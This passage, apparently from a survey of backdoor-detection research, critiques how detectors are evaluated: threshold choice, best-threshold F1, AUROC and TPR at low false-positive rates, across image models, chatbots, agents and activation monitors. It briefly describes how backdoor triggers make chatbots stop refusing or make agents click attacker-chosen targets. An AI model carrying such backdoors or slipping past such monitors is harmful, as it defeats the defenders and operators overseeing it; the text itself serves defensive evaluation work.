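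A single detector can have many settings, as with BEAT, a detector for chatbots proposed in *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). BEAT takes a harmful request that the model normally refuses and puts it before the user's prompt. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model stops refusing, and the detection score measures how far its answers have shifted. Yi and colleagues varied the number of harmful requests from 1 to 9, the number of sampled answers and their length from 1 to 100, and the measure of distance between answers. Detection was best at a length of 10 words, which they also use in their main experiments. Those experiments cover two datasets, including the one on which they compared lengths.

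The risk of bias is small in this case. The three distance measures had average AUROCs of 99.1% to 99.9%, so luck could have added little to the best score. Using short answers also has an independent justification, because a model that refuses does so in its first few words. Yi and colleagues chose the harmful request from a pool outside the test set, based on how consistently the model refused it. This choice adds no bias of this kind because it didn't use test labels.

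### When the bias matters

Liu and colleagues used about 19,000 test images for CIFAR-10. With that many images, even a useless detector would gain only about 0.009 in J from the threshold search, and a good one would gain much less. On one of the two CIFAR-10 models, TeCo's average F1 over seven attacks was 0.92, against 0.84 for FreqDetector and 0.66 for STRIP. Luck in choosing the threshold cannot explain gaps of 0.08 and 0.26. A reader could still doubt the result for other reasons, for example because no defender could have known the best threshold for each attack.

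Tests of language-model detectors are often much smaller. Yi and colleagues used 100 triggered prompts from each of two datasets and 100 benign ones. They report AUROC and the TPR at an FPR of 5%, so they do not search for the best J or F1. A paper that did so on a test of this size could gain several points from luck alone, so a difference of 0.03 between two detectors would mean little.

Using many images also doesn't protect against a lucky choice of attacks, because all the triggered images in one test usually share a trigger and a trained model. If a designer picks the version of a score that does best on seven attacks, the sample size for predicting its performance on an eighth is seven, however many images each attack contributes.

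### Splitting the test data

The simplest remedy is to divide the labelled data at random, choose the threshold on one part and report the result on the other. Because the second part was not used to choose the threshold, the J measured on it is right on average for that threshold. Every other choice that uses labels, such as the layer, the window length or the version of the score, must also be made using only the first part. Test sets often contain the same input with and without the trigger, and both copies should go into the same part, or the two parts will not be independent.

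Splitting the data makes the estimate of J less precise. In the example with normal scores and 100 inputs of each kind, J at a fixed threshold has a standard error of about 0.05. If half the data go into choosing the threshold, the standard error rises to 0.07, and the threshold is also worse because it rests on only 50 inputs of each kind. That is a large loss of precision for removing a bias of 0.03 from a single result. Splitting is easier to justify for a comparison over many attacks, where random errors average out and the bias does not. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, the standard error rises only from 0.005 to 0.007, so splitting loses the least precision where there is the least bias to remove.

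Cross-validation wastes less data than a single split. The evaluator divides the data into, for example, five parts, chooses the threshold on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every input counts towards the result, and each threshold is based on 80% of the data. But the five thresholds generally differ, so the result evaluates the procedure for choosing a threshold rather than a single threshold that a defender could adopt. The five thresholds are also chosen on mostly the same data, which makes the uncertainty of the results harder to estimate.

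Levis and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, which doesn't require reserving a separate part of the data for testing. The evaluator draws a new sample from the test data with replacement, finds the best threshold for that sample, and subtracts the threshold's J on the original data from its J on the new sample. The average difference over many repetitions estimates the bias, and the evaluator subtracts it from the reported result. They also recommend publishing the results at all thresholds, so that readers can look up the result for a threshold chosen beforehand.

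These methods correct for luck in choosing the threshold, but they all still choose it with labelled triggered inputs, and the held-out part contains the same attack as the part used for the choice. The corrected figure is therefore a fair estimate for a defender who already has examples of the trigger.

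## How the choice of threshold rule changed published rankings

The effect of a threshold rule is easiest to see when one paper scores the same detectors under several rules. Liu and colleagues did this for TeCo, a 2023 detector that measures how unevenly image corruptions change a model's predicted label.

The experiments covered seven attacks on image models, each of which poisoned 10% of the training data. BadNets stamps a patch on the image, Blended mixes in a fixed pattern, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The low-frequency attack avoids the frequency traces that FreqDetector detects. Input-aware, LIRA and SSBA use a different trigger for each image. The experiments used two model architectures for each of five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet200 and the traffic signs of GTSRB), giving ten dataset-model pairs.

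The main comparison uses the best F1 over all thresholds (the paper's Equation 5), computed separately for each attack in each pair. Averaged over the attacks, TeCo's F1 is higher than FreqDetector's in all ten pairs, by 0.03 to 0.19. The overall averages are 0.94 for TeCo, 0.82 for FreqDetector and 0.70 for STRIP.

The individual tests are less one-sided, and FreqDetector has the higher score in 24 of 68. It scores above 0.97 against Input-aware in nine of the ten pairs, but only 0.50 to 0.62 against WaNet, and these low scores reduce all its averages.

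### The reported F1 appears to be accuracy

Judging from their lowest values, the figures that Liu and colleagues call F1 are probably accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value is 0.526, which occurs seven times. It equals the share of clean images in the test set (10,000 of 19,000), and therefore the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing. The best F1 could not be below 0.64, because flagging every image achieves that. On GTSRB, the lowest value is 0.501, which is again the share of clean images (12,630 of 25,200).

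The paper reports both F1 and accuracy in a few additional experiments. The two agree to the last digit in all six cases, for example 0.8900 and 89.00% for one test on GTSRB. The error rates also suggest that the reported F1 is actually accuracy. Against the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, FreqDetector had a TPR of 0.71 and an FPR of 0.10, which give an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.78, but the reported F1 is 0.809. The software may have been set to compute micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts for both classes and equals accuracy.

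Liu and colleagues report the results for the other threshold rules as accuracy. If the inference is right, the main results can be compared directly with them. The comparisons below treat all of these results as accuracies.

### One threshold for every attack

The second rule uses the same threshold for all attacks. Liu and colleagues find the best threshold γₘ* for each of the M attacks and take the average:

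γ̄ = (1/M) Σₘ γₘ*.

A defender could not use this rule either, because every γₘ* comes from the labelled test data. But the threshold is no longer tuned to the attack being tested.

| Dataset and model | TeCo, best per attack | FreqDetector, best per attack | TeCo, shared | FreqDetector, shared | TeCo, 50 clean images | TeCo, constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 0.920 | 0.839 | 0.894 | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.852 |
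| CIFAR-10, MobileViT | 0.870 | 0.841 | 0.767 | 0.823 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| GTSRB, PreActResNet18 | 0.940 | 0.752 | 0.890 | 0.740 | 0.897 | 0.924 |
| GTSRB, MobileViT | 0.939 | 0.797 | 0.767 | 0.769 | 0.869 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 0.743 | 0.805 | 0.882 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileViT | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.738 | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.778 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet18 | 0.966 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.962 | 0.650 |
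| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileViT | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.878 | 0.792 | 0.938 | 0.757 |
| ImageNet200, mean of two models | 0.973 | 0.822 | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.971 | 0.761 |
| *Average of ten pairs* | *0.94* | *0.82* | *0.84* | *0.80* | *0.90* | *0.79* |

The table combines the two ImageNet200 models because Liu and colleagues seem to have swapped the models' labels between the main results and the appendix. If the labels were correct as printed, STRIP would be more accurate on one of the models with a shared threshold (0.81) than with the best threshold for each attack (0.70).

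With shared thresholds, TeCo leads in only five of the ten pairs, although it trails by just 0.002 in one of the others. Its average lead over FreqDetector shrinks from 0.12 to 0.04. On average, TeCo's score falls by 0.10 and FreqDetector's by 0.02. TeCo's largest drop in any pair is 0.20.

Some of TeCo's loss comes from averaging, because the mean of several good thresholds can be a bad threshold. Suppose the best thresholds for two attacks are 0.4 and 1.6. Their mean, 1.0, may miss most triggered inputs for the first attack and raise many false alarms for the second. In five pairs, a constant threshold of 1 was more accurate for TeCo than the average of the tuned thresholds. STRIP did even worse on GTSRB with MobileViT, where its accuracy was 0.4988, exactly what flagging every image would give. The attacks that STRIP cannot detect may have caused this, since their best thresholds can lie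 at the end of the scale.

Liu and colleagues also tried constant thresholds of 0 and 0.5. With the most accurate of the four shared thresholds for each pair, TeCo averages 0.88 and beats even FreqDetector's best-threshold result in eight of ten pairs. Choosing among the four again requires the test labels, so a defender could not rely on reaching 0.88. Still, this result means that TeCo's five losses do not prove that it needs a separate threshold for each attack.

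### Thresholds from clean images, and a constant

The third rule needs no triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues set TeCo's threshold to the mean score of a few clean images. Average accuracy was 0.88 with one image and 0.90 with 10 or 50, which is higher than with the shared threshold tuned on attacks. This is probably because clean images reveal how a particular backdoored model behaves, whereas the shared threshold is a compromise between up to seven models.

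They did not apply this rule to the competitors. A partial comparison is still possible because FreqDetector's accuracy at its best threshold is an upper limit on its accuracy under any threshold rule. TeCo with 50 clean images exceeds that limit in eight of ten pairs. The exceptions are the two CIFAR-10 models, where TeCo scores 0.81 and 0.78 and FreqDetector's maximum is 0.84 on both. On average, TeCo would therefore still be more accurate by at least 0.08 for a defender with clean images.

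The mean is an unusual threshold because it does not fix the FPR. If the clean scores had a symmetric distribution, half of the clean inputs would lie above it. TeCo's average accuracy of 0.90 on a nearly balanced test set implies an FPR of at most about 20%, so its clean scores must be skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. The same rule could work far worse for a detector whose scores are distributed differently.

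The last rule is a constant threshold. TeCo's score is a standard deviation, so it is never negative, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes it easy to choose 1 without any data. With that threshold, TeCo's average accuracy is 0.79, which they call competitive with FreqDetector. They had tried three constants, and 1 was only slightly better on average than 0.5 (0.78). On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, 0.5 was clearly better. With PreActResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, accuracy was 0.79 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.65 with a threshold of 1.

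The closest equivalent for FreqDetector is its original mode, which doesn't tune a threshold on the attacks. Liu and colleagues report the shares of clean and triggered images that this mode classifies correctly, apparently for the PreActResNet18 models. Combined, these shares give an average accuracy of 0.80 over the four datasets other than ImageNet200. TeCo with a threshold of 1 also averages 0.80 on those datasets and models. TeCo is more accurate on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and FreqDetector is more accurate on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. From the main results, a reader would have expected TeCo to lead by more than 0.1.

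The choice of threshold also affects how well FreqDetector appears to perform against the low-frequency attack, which was designed to evade it. In the original mode, FreqDetector caught 54% of these triggers on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 3%. With the best threshold for the attack, it caught 71% at an FPR of 10%. Liu and colleagues conclude that FreqDetector performs well against the attack with a suitable threshold, and that including it in the comparison was fair. But a defender who kept the original mode would have missed nearly half of the triggers.

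### Why the right threshold moves

TeCo's score depends on the model as well as the image. Each attack produces a different backdoored model, so the same clean image can get a different score for each attack. FreqDetector uses only the image, so its scores for clean images stay the same across all attacks on a dataset. This probably explains why FreqDetector loses so little with a shared threshold.

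Liu and colleagues tested how well one TeCo threshold works across attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18. They used the best threshold for the BadNets attack against the other six attacks. The average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.92 when each attack had its own threshold. The false positive rate varied from 10% to 21%, even though the clean images were the same. These results may be better than usual, because this is also a dataset and model for which the shared threshold reduced TeCo's performance only slightly.

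The threshold moves much further if the model has no backdoor. When Liu and colleagues took thresholds from backdoored GTSRB models and applied them to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. They suggest treating a very high FPR on clean images as a sign that a model has no backdoor. Defenders usually do not know whether their model has a backdoor, so a threshold tuned on known attacks could block more than half of the requests to a harmless model.

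Best-threshold results don't show these shifts in scores because the evaluator moves the threshold to match them. The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' claim that TeCo is about five times as stable as its competitors. They base the claim on how much each detector's results vary between attacks, but they compute this variation after choosing a separate threshold for each attack. It therefore measures how consistently TeCo's score separates clean from triggered images. TeCo's accuracy could vary much more if it were deployed with one threshold for all attacks.

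Suitable thresholds can differ even more between datasets. Beatrix flags inputs whose internal features deviate from those of clean samples in the same class. According to Liu and colleagues, its appropriate threshold is about 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.0 on GTSRB, which is about 50 times as high.

Such a shift does little harm if it shows up in clean data. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) compared Beatrix with the paper's own method, CCA-UD, and three others. It used all five to find poisoned samples in training data, but the threshold problem is the same for live inputs. For each method, the paper chose the threshold whose average FPR on a small clean validation set was closest to 5%. Beatrix then had FPRs of 3% to 7% in the poisoned classes of the digit dataset MNIST, and 7% to 9% in those of a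 traffic-sign dataset. The rule for setting Beatrix's threshold therefore works fairly well, even though the threshold's value does not carry over between datasets.

For two of the older methods, Guo and colleagues found no threshold that worked in all cases. One was Activation Clustering, which splits each class's training samples into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. In one of the MNIST attacks, it had a TPR of 0.99 when 26% of the target class was poisoned. At 36%, its TPR was 0 because the poisoned cluster was too large for the threshold to flag, although the method still separated the poisoned samples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

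Under best-threshold reporting, Activation Clustering would appear nearly perfect in both cases. But a defender could not find that threshold from clean data, because it depends on how many samples the attacker poisoned. The other method, Cluster Impurity, smooths the images in a cluster and checks whether the model's predictions change. Its threshold was also hard to set, so Guo and colleagues report only AUROC for these two methods on their other tasks.

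### Thresholds in two papers from 2026

Park and colleagues calculated F1 scores at fixed thresholds. They used a threshold of 8.5 for their own detector, STAR, for every model and attack. The thresholds were 1.5 for ONION and 0.5 for Chain-of-Scrutiny (CoS), which checks a model's reasoning for consistency. CoS normally gives a yes-or-no verdict, so they had the model state its confidence and used that as the score. They do not say how they chose the three thresholds. STAR's threshold was not tuned separately for each test, but test results may have influenced the choice of 8.5.

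These thresholds sometimes put STAR itself at a disadvantage. In one test, the attacker hid the trigger rule in the system instruction of the language model Qwen3 32B, which then answered common-sense questions. STAR had an F1 of 0.71 and CoS had 0.96, but STAR's AUROC was 1.0000, against 0.977 for CoS. A different threshold would therefore have given STAR an F1 close to 1 and reversed the ranking. The ranking by F1 also differs from the ranking by AUROC in two more tests of this attack on the same model, one with maths problems and one with multi-step reasoning questions.

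Park and colleagues argue that such low scores reflect the threshold and that a simple adjustment would correct them. This is plausible for the F1 scores, but a defender would need to know which adjustment to make. On the same model and questions, the threshold of 8.5 gave an F1 of 0.96 against each of the other two attacks. One slightly different threshold might have worked for all three attacks, or each might need its own. The published results do not show which.

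A different threshold cannot explain all the low figures, though. For the instruction attack on the smaller Qwen3 8B with maths problems, Park and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.30, but they also report that STAR caught every attack at an FPR of 1%. If so, a looser threshold would still catch every attack, and a stricter one would have an FPR of at most 1%, so balanced accuracy could never fall below 0.495. The 0.30 is probably a calculation error or a different measure.

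*BlackMirror*, the detector for text-to-image models, has a default threshold of 0.999. Its developers chose this from five values by comparing F1 and FPR on the attacks, and the main text mentions no separate validation set. With only five candidates, luck can't have improved the results much, but choosing the threshold this way still requires triggered prompts that a defender would not have.

On average, BlackMirror has a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 15%. UFID, a detector that looks for unusually similar images when the prompt changes slightly, has a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 49%. In seven of eight tests, BlackMirror has a lower FPR and a TPR at least as high. A stricter threshold could lower UFID's FPR to match BlackMirror's in those tests, but it could not raise UFID's TPR, which would still be no higher than BlackMirror's.

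The eighth test used VillanDiffusion, an attack that always produces the same image. UFID caught 83% of triggered prompts with no false positives, while BlackMirror caught all of them at an FPR of 28%. UFID has the higher F1 (0.91 against 0.80), but this comparison does depend on the thresholds. Without results at other thresholds, a reader cannot tell which detector would catch more attacks at the same FPR.

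### The case for best-threshold reporting

Researchers who propose a new detection score mainly want to know whether it separates clean from triggered inputs better than earlier scores do. A defender can replace a bad threshold more easily than a bad score. Reporting each detector at its best threshold keeps a poorly chosen threshold from hiding a good score. It can also show that a detector fails at every threshold, as FreqDetector did against WaNet, where its accuracy was at most 0.62.

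Default thresholds can also be unfair to older detectors when researchers test them in new settings. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* compares DFBScanner, which scans a model's last layer for signs of a backdoor, with seven other scanners on models with 12 architectures. Three of the seven, NC, DQ and MM-BD, came with fixed thresholds that were no longer optimal for new combinations of architecture and dataset, so DFBScanner's developers retuned them for each combination "to achieve a fair comparison". Even so, DQ, the best of the three, found 64% of backdoored models at an FPR of 11%, while DFBScanner found 97% at an FPR of 1%. With the old thresholds, readers could not have told whether DQ did worse because of its score or its outdated threshold.

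This is a good reason to adapt a threshold to a new architecture or dataset, which a defender can know in advance. It does not justify adapting the threshold to each attack, as Liu and colleagues do with Equation 5, because the defender does not know which attack to expect. It also does not require tuning on the test data. The developers of DFBScanner trained a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to configure the scanners. The nearest equivalent for a detector of triggered inputs is to tune the threshold on one known attack and test it on others, as Liu and colleagues did with BadNets.

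The argument about score quality also depends on someone being able to find a good threshold later. This is largely possible for TeCo, which came within 0.04 of its best-threshold accuracy on average when the threshold was set with 50 clean images. Clean data are not enough to set a good threshold for Activation Clustering, because they do not show how much of a class the attacker has poisoned. Both methods can look excellent at their best thresholds, so a reader who wants to know which one is usable also needs a result at a threshold that a defender could have set.

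## Comparing detectors by AUROC or at a fixed false-positive rate

Evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold for each detector by reporting AUROC, which uses the whole ROC curve. They can also fix the FPR and compare how many triggered inputs each detector catches at that rate. The two approaches can rank detectors differently because AUROC gives very little weight to the low FPRs at which most defenders have to work.

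### What AUROC averages

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df,

where TPR(f) is the TPR at the threshold whose FPR is f. On a test set, this means using the score of each clean input as the threshold in turn, recording the share of triggered inputs above it (with ties as half), and averaging the results. The answer is the same as from counting pairs.

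Computing AUROC doesn't involve choosing the best threshold, so it avoids the upward bias of a maximized J or F1. A useless detector gets 0.5 on average, however small the test set. Picking the best of ten versions of a score by AUROC on the test data would bring the bias back, though. AUROC also stays the same when prevalence changes. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it either, so it can be used to compare a score in bits with a score in tokens.

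AUROC weights all FPRs equally, which is a problem for defenders who can tolerate few false alarms. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of the range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC. More generally, if a detector has a TPR of t at an FPR of f, its AUROC can lie anywhere between t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t). A detector that catches nothing at an FPR of 1% can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99.

### The case for AUROC

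Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, detect poisoned examples in the training data of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They use AUROC as their main metric because they consider the ranking of samples most important. A defender can decide afterwards how many of the top-ranked samples to remove. They also report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, but point out that a defender could hardly set a threshold to reach exactly that TPR.

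The argument suits their task, because deleting clean training data does little harm. In one experiment, about 230 of 2.3 million image-caption pairs contained a patch trigger. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, nearly all of them clean, and trained a new model on the rest. The ASR fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. A chatbot that blocked a tenth of its clean requests would be much less useful, so an inference-time defender can use only a much smaller part of the ROC curve.

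The two metrics mostly agree in their experiments, but they ranked two detectors differently against a trigger that applies a photo filter. An outlier detector called DAO had a higher AUROC than Cognitive Distillation, an older backdoor detector (0.996 against 0.983), but Cognitive Distillation had a slightly lower FPR at a TPR of 95% (0.24% against 0.27%).

Reporting both metrics also helps catch errors. In one test, Huang and colleagues give another outlier detector, isolation forest, an AUROC of 0.82 and a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 0.05%. That operating point requires an AUROC of at least 0.949 by the bounds above, so one of the figures must be wrong.

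Yi and colleagues evaluate BEAT, their backdoor detector for chatbots, by AUROC because it is "threshold-free". They treat the threshold as a separate problem, which an operator can solve later with harmless prompts. This makes sense for research on new scores, because a good detector needs a score that ranks prompts well. They also report the TPR at an FPR of 5%, because a defender wants to catch triggered prompts without disrupting normal use.

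### Two detectors whose ROC curves cross

Suppose detector A is the earlier example with normal scores (standard deviation 1, means 0 and 2). Detector B scores 60% of triggered inputs higher than any clean input, and its scores for the other 40% have the same distribution as its scores for clean inputs. This could happen if B detects one kind of trigger but not another.

For A, the difference between a random triggered score and a random clean score is normal with mean 2 and variance 2. It is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), so the AUROC is 0.92. At an FPR of f, B flags the 60% it recognises and a share f of the rest, which gives

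TPR = 0.6 + 0.4f.

So B's ROC curve is a straight line from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.80. Its J is 0.6(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0. For any prevalence up to 50%, its F1 is also highest there, at 0.75.

| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | **0.92** | 0.80 |
| Best J | **0.68** | 0.60 |
| Best F1 at 50% prevalence | **0.84** | 0.75 |
| Best F1 at 10% prevalence | 0.61 | **0.75** |
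| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.14 | **0.60** |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.37 | **0.60** |
| TPR at 5% FPR | **0.64** | 0.62 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | **0.76** | 0.64 |
| TPR at 50% FPR | **0.98** | 0.80 |

B catches more triggered inputs than A below an FPR of about 4.5%, where the curves cross, and fewer above it. A has the higher AUROC because more than 95% of the FPR range lies above the crossing. A also scores higher on J and on F1 at 50% prevalence because those scores are computed for A at FPRs of 16% and 20%. At 10% prevalence, false alarms reduce F1 more, and B scores higher.

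In a service with an FPR limit of 1%, B would catch 60 of every 100 triggered requests and A would catch 37. Whether B is the better choice also depends on which 40% it misses, because an attacker who learned which triggers B cannot recognise would use only those, and B's TPR would fall to its FPR.

AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR also rank two detectors differently in results from Yi and colleagues, who compared ONION with Paraphrase. Paraphrase translates a prompt into German and back and measures how much the model's answer changes. On MaliciousInstruct, a dataset of harmful prompts, they tested three triggers in each of three fine-tuned models. Paraphrase had the higher average AUROC (0.90 against 0.78), but ONION had the higher average TPR at a 5% FPR (0.49 against 0.38).

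ONION's results resemble those of detector B. It caught 87% of prompts with a three-word trigger and 60% of those with a long passage as the trigger, but none with the single word "SUDO". Paraphrase gave most triggered prompts fairly high scores, but often not higher than those of the top 5% of clean prompts. In two tests on Mistral 7B, its AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.88, but it caught no triggered prompts at an FPR of 5%.

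### Fourteen detectors for screen-operating agents

A larger comparison comes from *IDEA*, the study of agents that operate graphical interfaces. Such an agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, and responds with an action such as a click. The researchers built five backdoored versions of the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each with triggers in 10% of its training steps:

- Patch puts an icon in a corner of the screen and makes the agent click a fixed position.
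- Popup shows a banner and makes the agent click it.
- Grounding puts the icon at a random position and makes the agent click the icon itself.
- Adaptive-Blend covers the whole screen with a faint pattern of icons.
- TypeText uses the same icon as Patch but makes the agent type the attacker's text.

The study's proposed detector, also called IDEA, works in two stages. It first measures how far the agent's internal state is from the average clean state, in units of the normal spread (the Mahalanobis distance). A step within the normal range gets the lowest possible score and never raises an alarm. About 5% of clean steps go on to the second stage, where IDEA changes the instruction, blurs parts of the screen, and records how far each change moves the internal state. A step looks suspicious if one part of the screen affects the internal state unusually strongly or the instruction affects it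 unusually little.

The researchers adapted 13 other detectors to the same task. One of them, the Mahalanobis screen, uses only the distance computed in IDEA's first stage as its score. All 14 detectors used the same clean data for calibration, about 600 steps, and computed their thresholds from clean scores alone. Only steps where a backdoor fired count as positives. The results are averages over 20 random splits of the clean data.

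| Attack | Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% target FPR | TPR at 0.5% target FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | IDEA | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.702 |
| | PCA residual | 0.990 | 0.580 | 0.288 |
| | Mahalanobis screen | 0.989 | 0.532 | 0.276 |
| | Cosine spectrum | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.491 |
| Adaptive-Blend | IDEA | 0.990 | 0.898 | 0.569 |
| | PCA residual | 0.995 | 0.892 | 0.711 |
| | Mahalanobis screen | 0.995 | 0.891 | 0.713 |
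| | TeCo | 0.882 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Popup | IBD-PSC | 0.895 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| *Average of five attacks* | IDEA | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.844 |
| | PCA residual | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.793 |
| | Mahalanobis screen | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.788 |

The three leading detectors in the table have nearly the same average AUROC. But at a target FPR of 1%, IDEA misses about 3% of fired backdoors, while the other two miss 11% to 12%. IDEA's measured FPR was 0.6% to 0.8%, compared with 0.8% to 1.0% for the Mahalanobis screen, so a looser threshold does not explain its lower miss rate.

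In the Grounding results, the ROC curves of two detectors cross. Cosine spectrum, which compares the agent's internal state with its states under other instructions, has a clearly lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis screen, but at a 1% false-positive target it catches 74% of fired backdoors and the screen catches 53%.

TeCo and IBD-PSC show that a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still catch few backdoors. IBD-PSC amplifies some of the model's internal weights and checks whether the original action stays probable. On Popup, it has an AUROC of almost 0.9 but catches fewer than 3% of fired backdoors. On Adaptive-Blend, TeCo catches 0.6%, fewer than it would by flagging 1% of inputs at random. Both methods were originally designed for image classifiers, and these results are little evidence of how well they work on them.

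IDEA's AUROC mostly measures its first stage, as the researchers acknowledge. On Adaptive-Blend, about 98.4% of fired backdoors and 5% of clean steps pass to the second stage. If the second stage assigned scores at random, the AUROC would fall only from the reported 0.990 to about 0.967. At an FPR of 1%, however, the detector would catch only about 20% of the fired backdoors instead of 90%.

The ranking also depends on the target FPR. On Adaptive-Blend, IDEA is level with the Mahalanobis screen at 1% but well behind at 0.5%. On Patch, it is slightly ahead at 1% but slightly behind at 0.5%. The researchers caution that on the harder attacks, one or two clean scores determine IDEA's threshold at 0.5%, and they make claims only for the 1% target.

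An earlier version of the experiment tested false-positive rates as low as 0.1%. On Grounding, the Mahalanobis screen did better than an early formula for IDEA's score at 0.5% (0.63 vs. 0.46), but worse at 0.1% (0.09 vs. 0.26).

Researchers can still fit a score to the test attacks when the FPR is fixed. IDEA's final formula was chosen after the results for all five attacks were known, so it was also tested on two new backdoored models. On one with a new full-screen trigger, IDEA caught 97.5% of fired backdoors and the Mahalanobis screen caught 99.8%. On a larger model with the Grounding attack, IDEA caught 88%, the screen 30%, and the early formula 95%. IDEA was the only detector that did well on both models, though it was not the best on either.

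### The same gap in activation monitors

The gap between AUROC and detection at a low FPR also appears outside backdoor detection. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao (2026) studied monitors that read a language model's internal activations. One task was to recognise high-stakes requests. The best monitor, which combined activations with text features, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of these requests at a threshold certified for an FPR of 5%.

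The certificate means that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of ordinary requests would raise an alarm. With only 69 ordinary requests for calibration, the threshold had to be the highest of their scores. The measured FPR was 0.7%, so part of the gap comes from the cautious threshold rather than the score. At the looser threshold, certified for an FPR of at most 10%, the monitor caught 74% at a measured FPR of 2.3%.

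A monitor that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, less than 0.02 below the combined monitor's. But at the 5% threshold, it caught 38% of high-stakes requests, while the combined monitor caught 64%. The text-only monitor's measured FPR was slightly lower (0.3%), which may explain some of this difference.

### What each metric assumes about the threshold

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) explains what a metric assumes about how the operator sets the threshold. A detector's expected loss depends on the costs and prevalence in deployment, and on how the operator sets the threshold in response. If all cost ratios between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each way of choosing the threshold leads to a different familiar metric.

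| How the operator chooses the threshold | Metric that determines the expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always uses the same threshold | Error rate |
| Picks a threshold at random from the range of scores | Mean absolute error |
| Treats scores as probabilities and sets the threshold by the cost ratio | Brier score (mean squared error) |
| Decides what share of inputs to flag | AUROC |
| Knows the best threshold for every cost ratio | Refinement loss (the part of the Brier score that recalibration cannot remove) |

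Consider an operator who is equally likely to flag any share of the inputs, from none to all. At prevalence p, the average error rate is

½ + p(1 − p)(1 − 2 × AUROC).

On a test set where half the inputs contain the trigger, this is 0.29 for detector A and 0.35 for detector B. A higher AUROC therefore always means fewer errors for this operator. But B would be better for a service that can block at most 1% of its clean requests.

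David Hand argued in 2009 that AUROC is incoherent as a measure of expected loss. If the operator always uses the best threshold for the current costs, AUROC corresponds to an average loss over different cost ratios. The weights in that average depend on the detector's own scores, so they differ between detectors. Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every detector.

Half of Detector A's clean scores are below 0, so half the weight in AUROC falls on thresholds below 0. When half the inputs are triggered, such a threshold is best only if a missed trigger is at least 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm. For a weaker detector with a mean triggered score of 1, the corresponding figure is 1.6. The relative weight that F1 gives to missed triggers and false alarms also varies between detectors.

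Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that the inconsistency comes from assuming that the operator always uses the best threshold. If the operator instead chooses what share of inputs to flag, AUROC has the same linear relation to expected loss for every detector. AUROC therefore has a coherent meaning, but a defender with a strict limit on false alarms still needs a different metric.

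### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC restricts the average to FPRs that a defender could accept. For a limit of β, it is

(1/β) ∫₀^β TPR(f) df,

the average TPR over FPRs from 0 to β. Some researchers leave out the division by β. The software library scikit-learn rescales the result so that random scores give 0.5. Published values are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention and the same limit.

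| Highest FPR included | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 100% (ordinary AUROC) | 0.92 | 0.80 |

When the FPR is limited to at most 10%, B still has the higher partial AUROC, although A catches more triggered inputs at an FPR of exactly 10% (a TPR of 0.76 against 0.64). Partial AUROC suits a defender who knows the acceptable range of FPRs but not the exact target. If the target is known, the TPR at that FPR is a more direct comparison.

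Gao also tried partial AUROC as a training objective for a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training for FPRs up to 10% lowered the ordinary AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold certified for 10%, the TPR rose from 0.78 to 0.81 and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have kept the monitor that did worse at that threshold. This is only an example, because Gao had already looked at the test results, and a similar attempt for 5% lowered the TPR from 0.72 to 0.57.

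### Reading the threshold off the test set

Reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR is not always fixed-threshold reporting. Many evaluators read the TPR off the ROC curve of the test data, placing the threshold so that exactly 1% of the clean test inputs lie above it. This is milder than maximising J or F1, because it does not adapt the threshold to the triggered inputs, but it still requires labels showing which test inputs are clean, and a defender would not have those.

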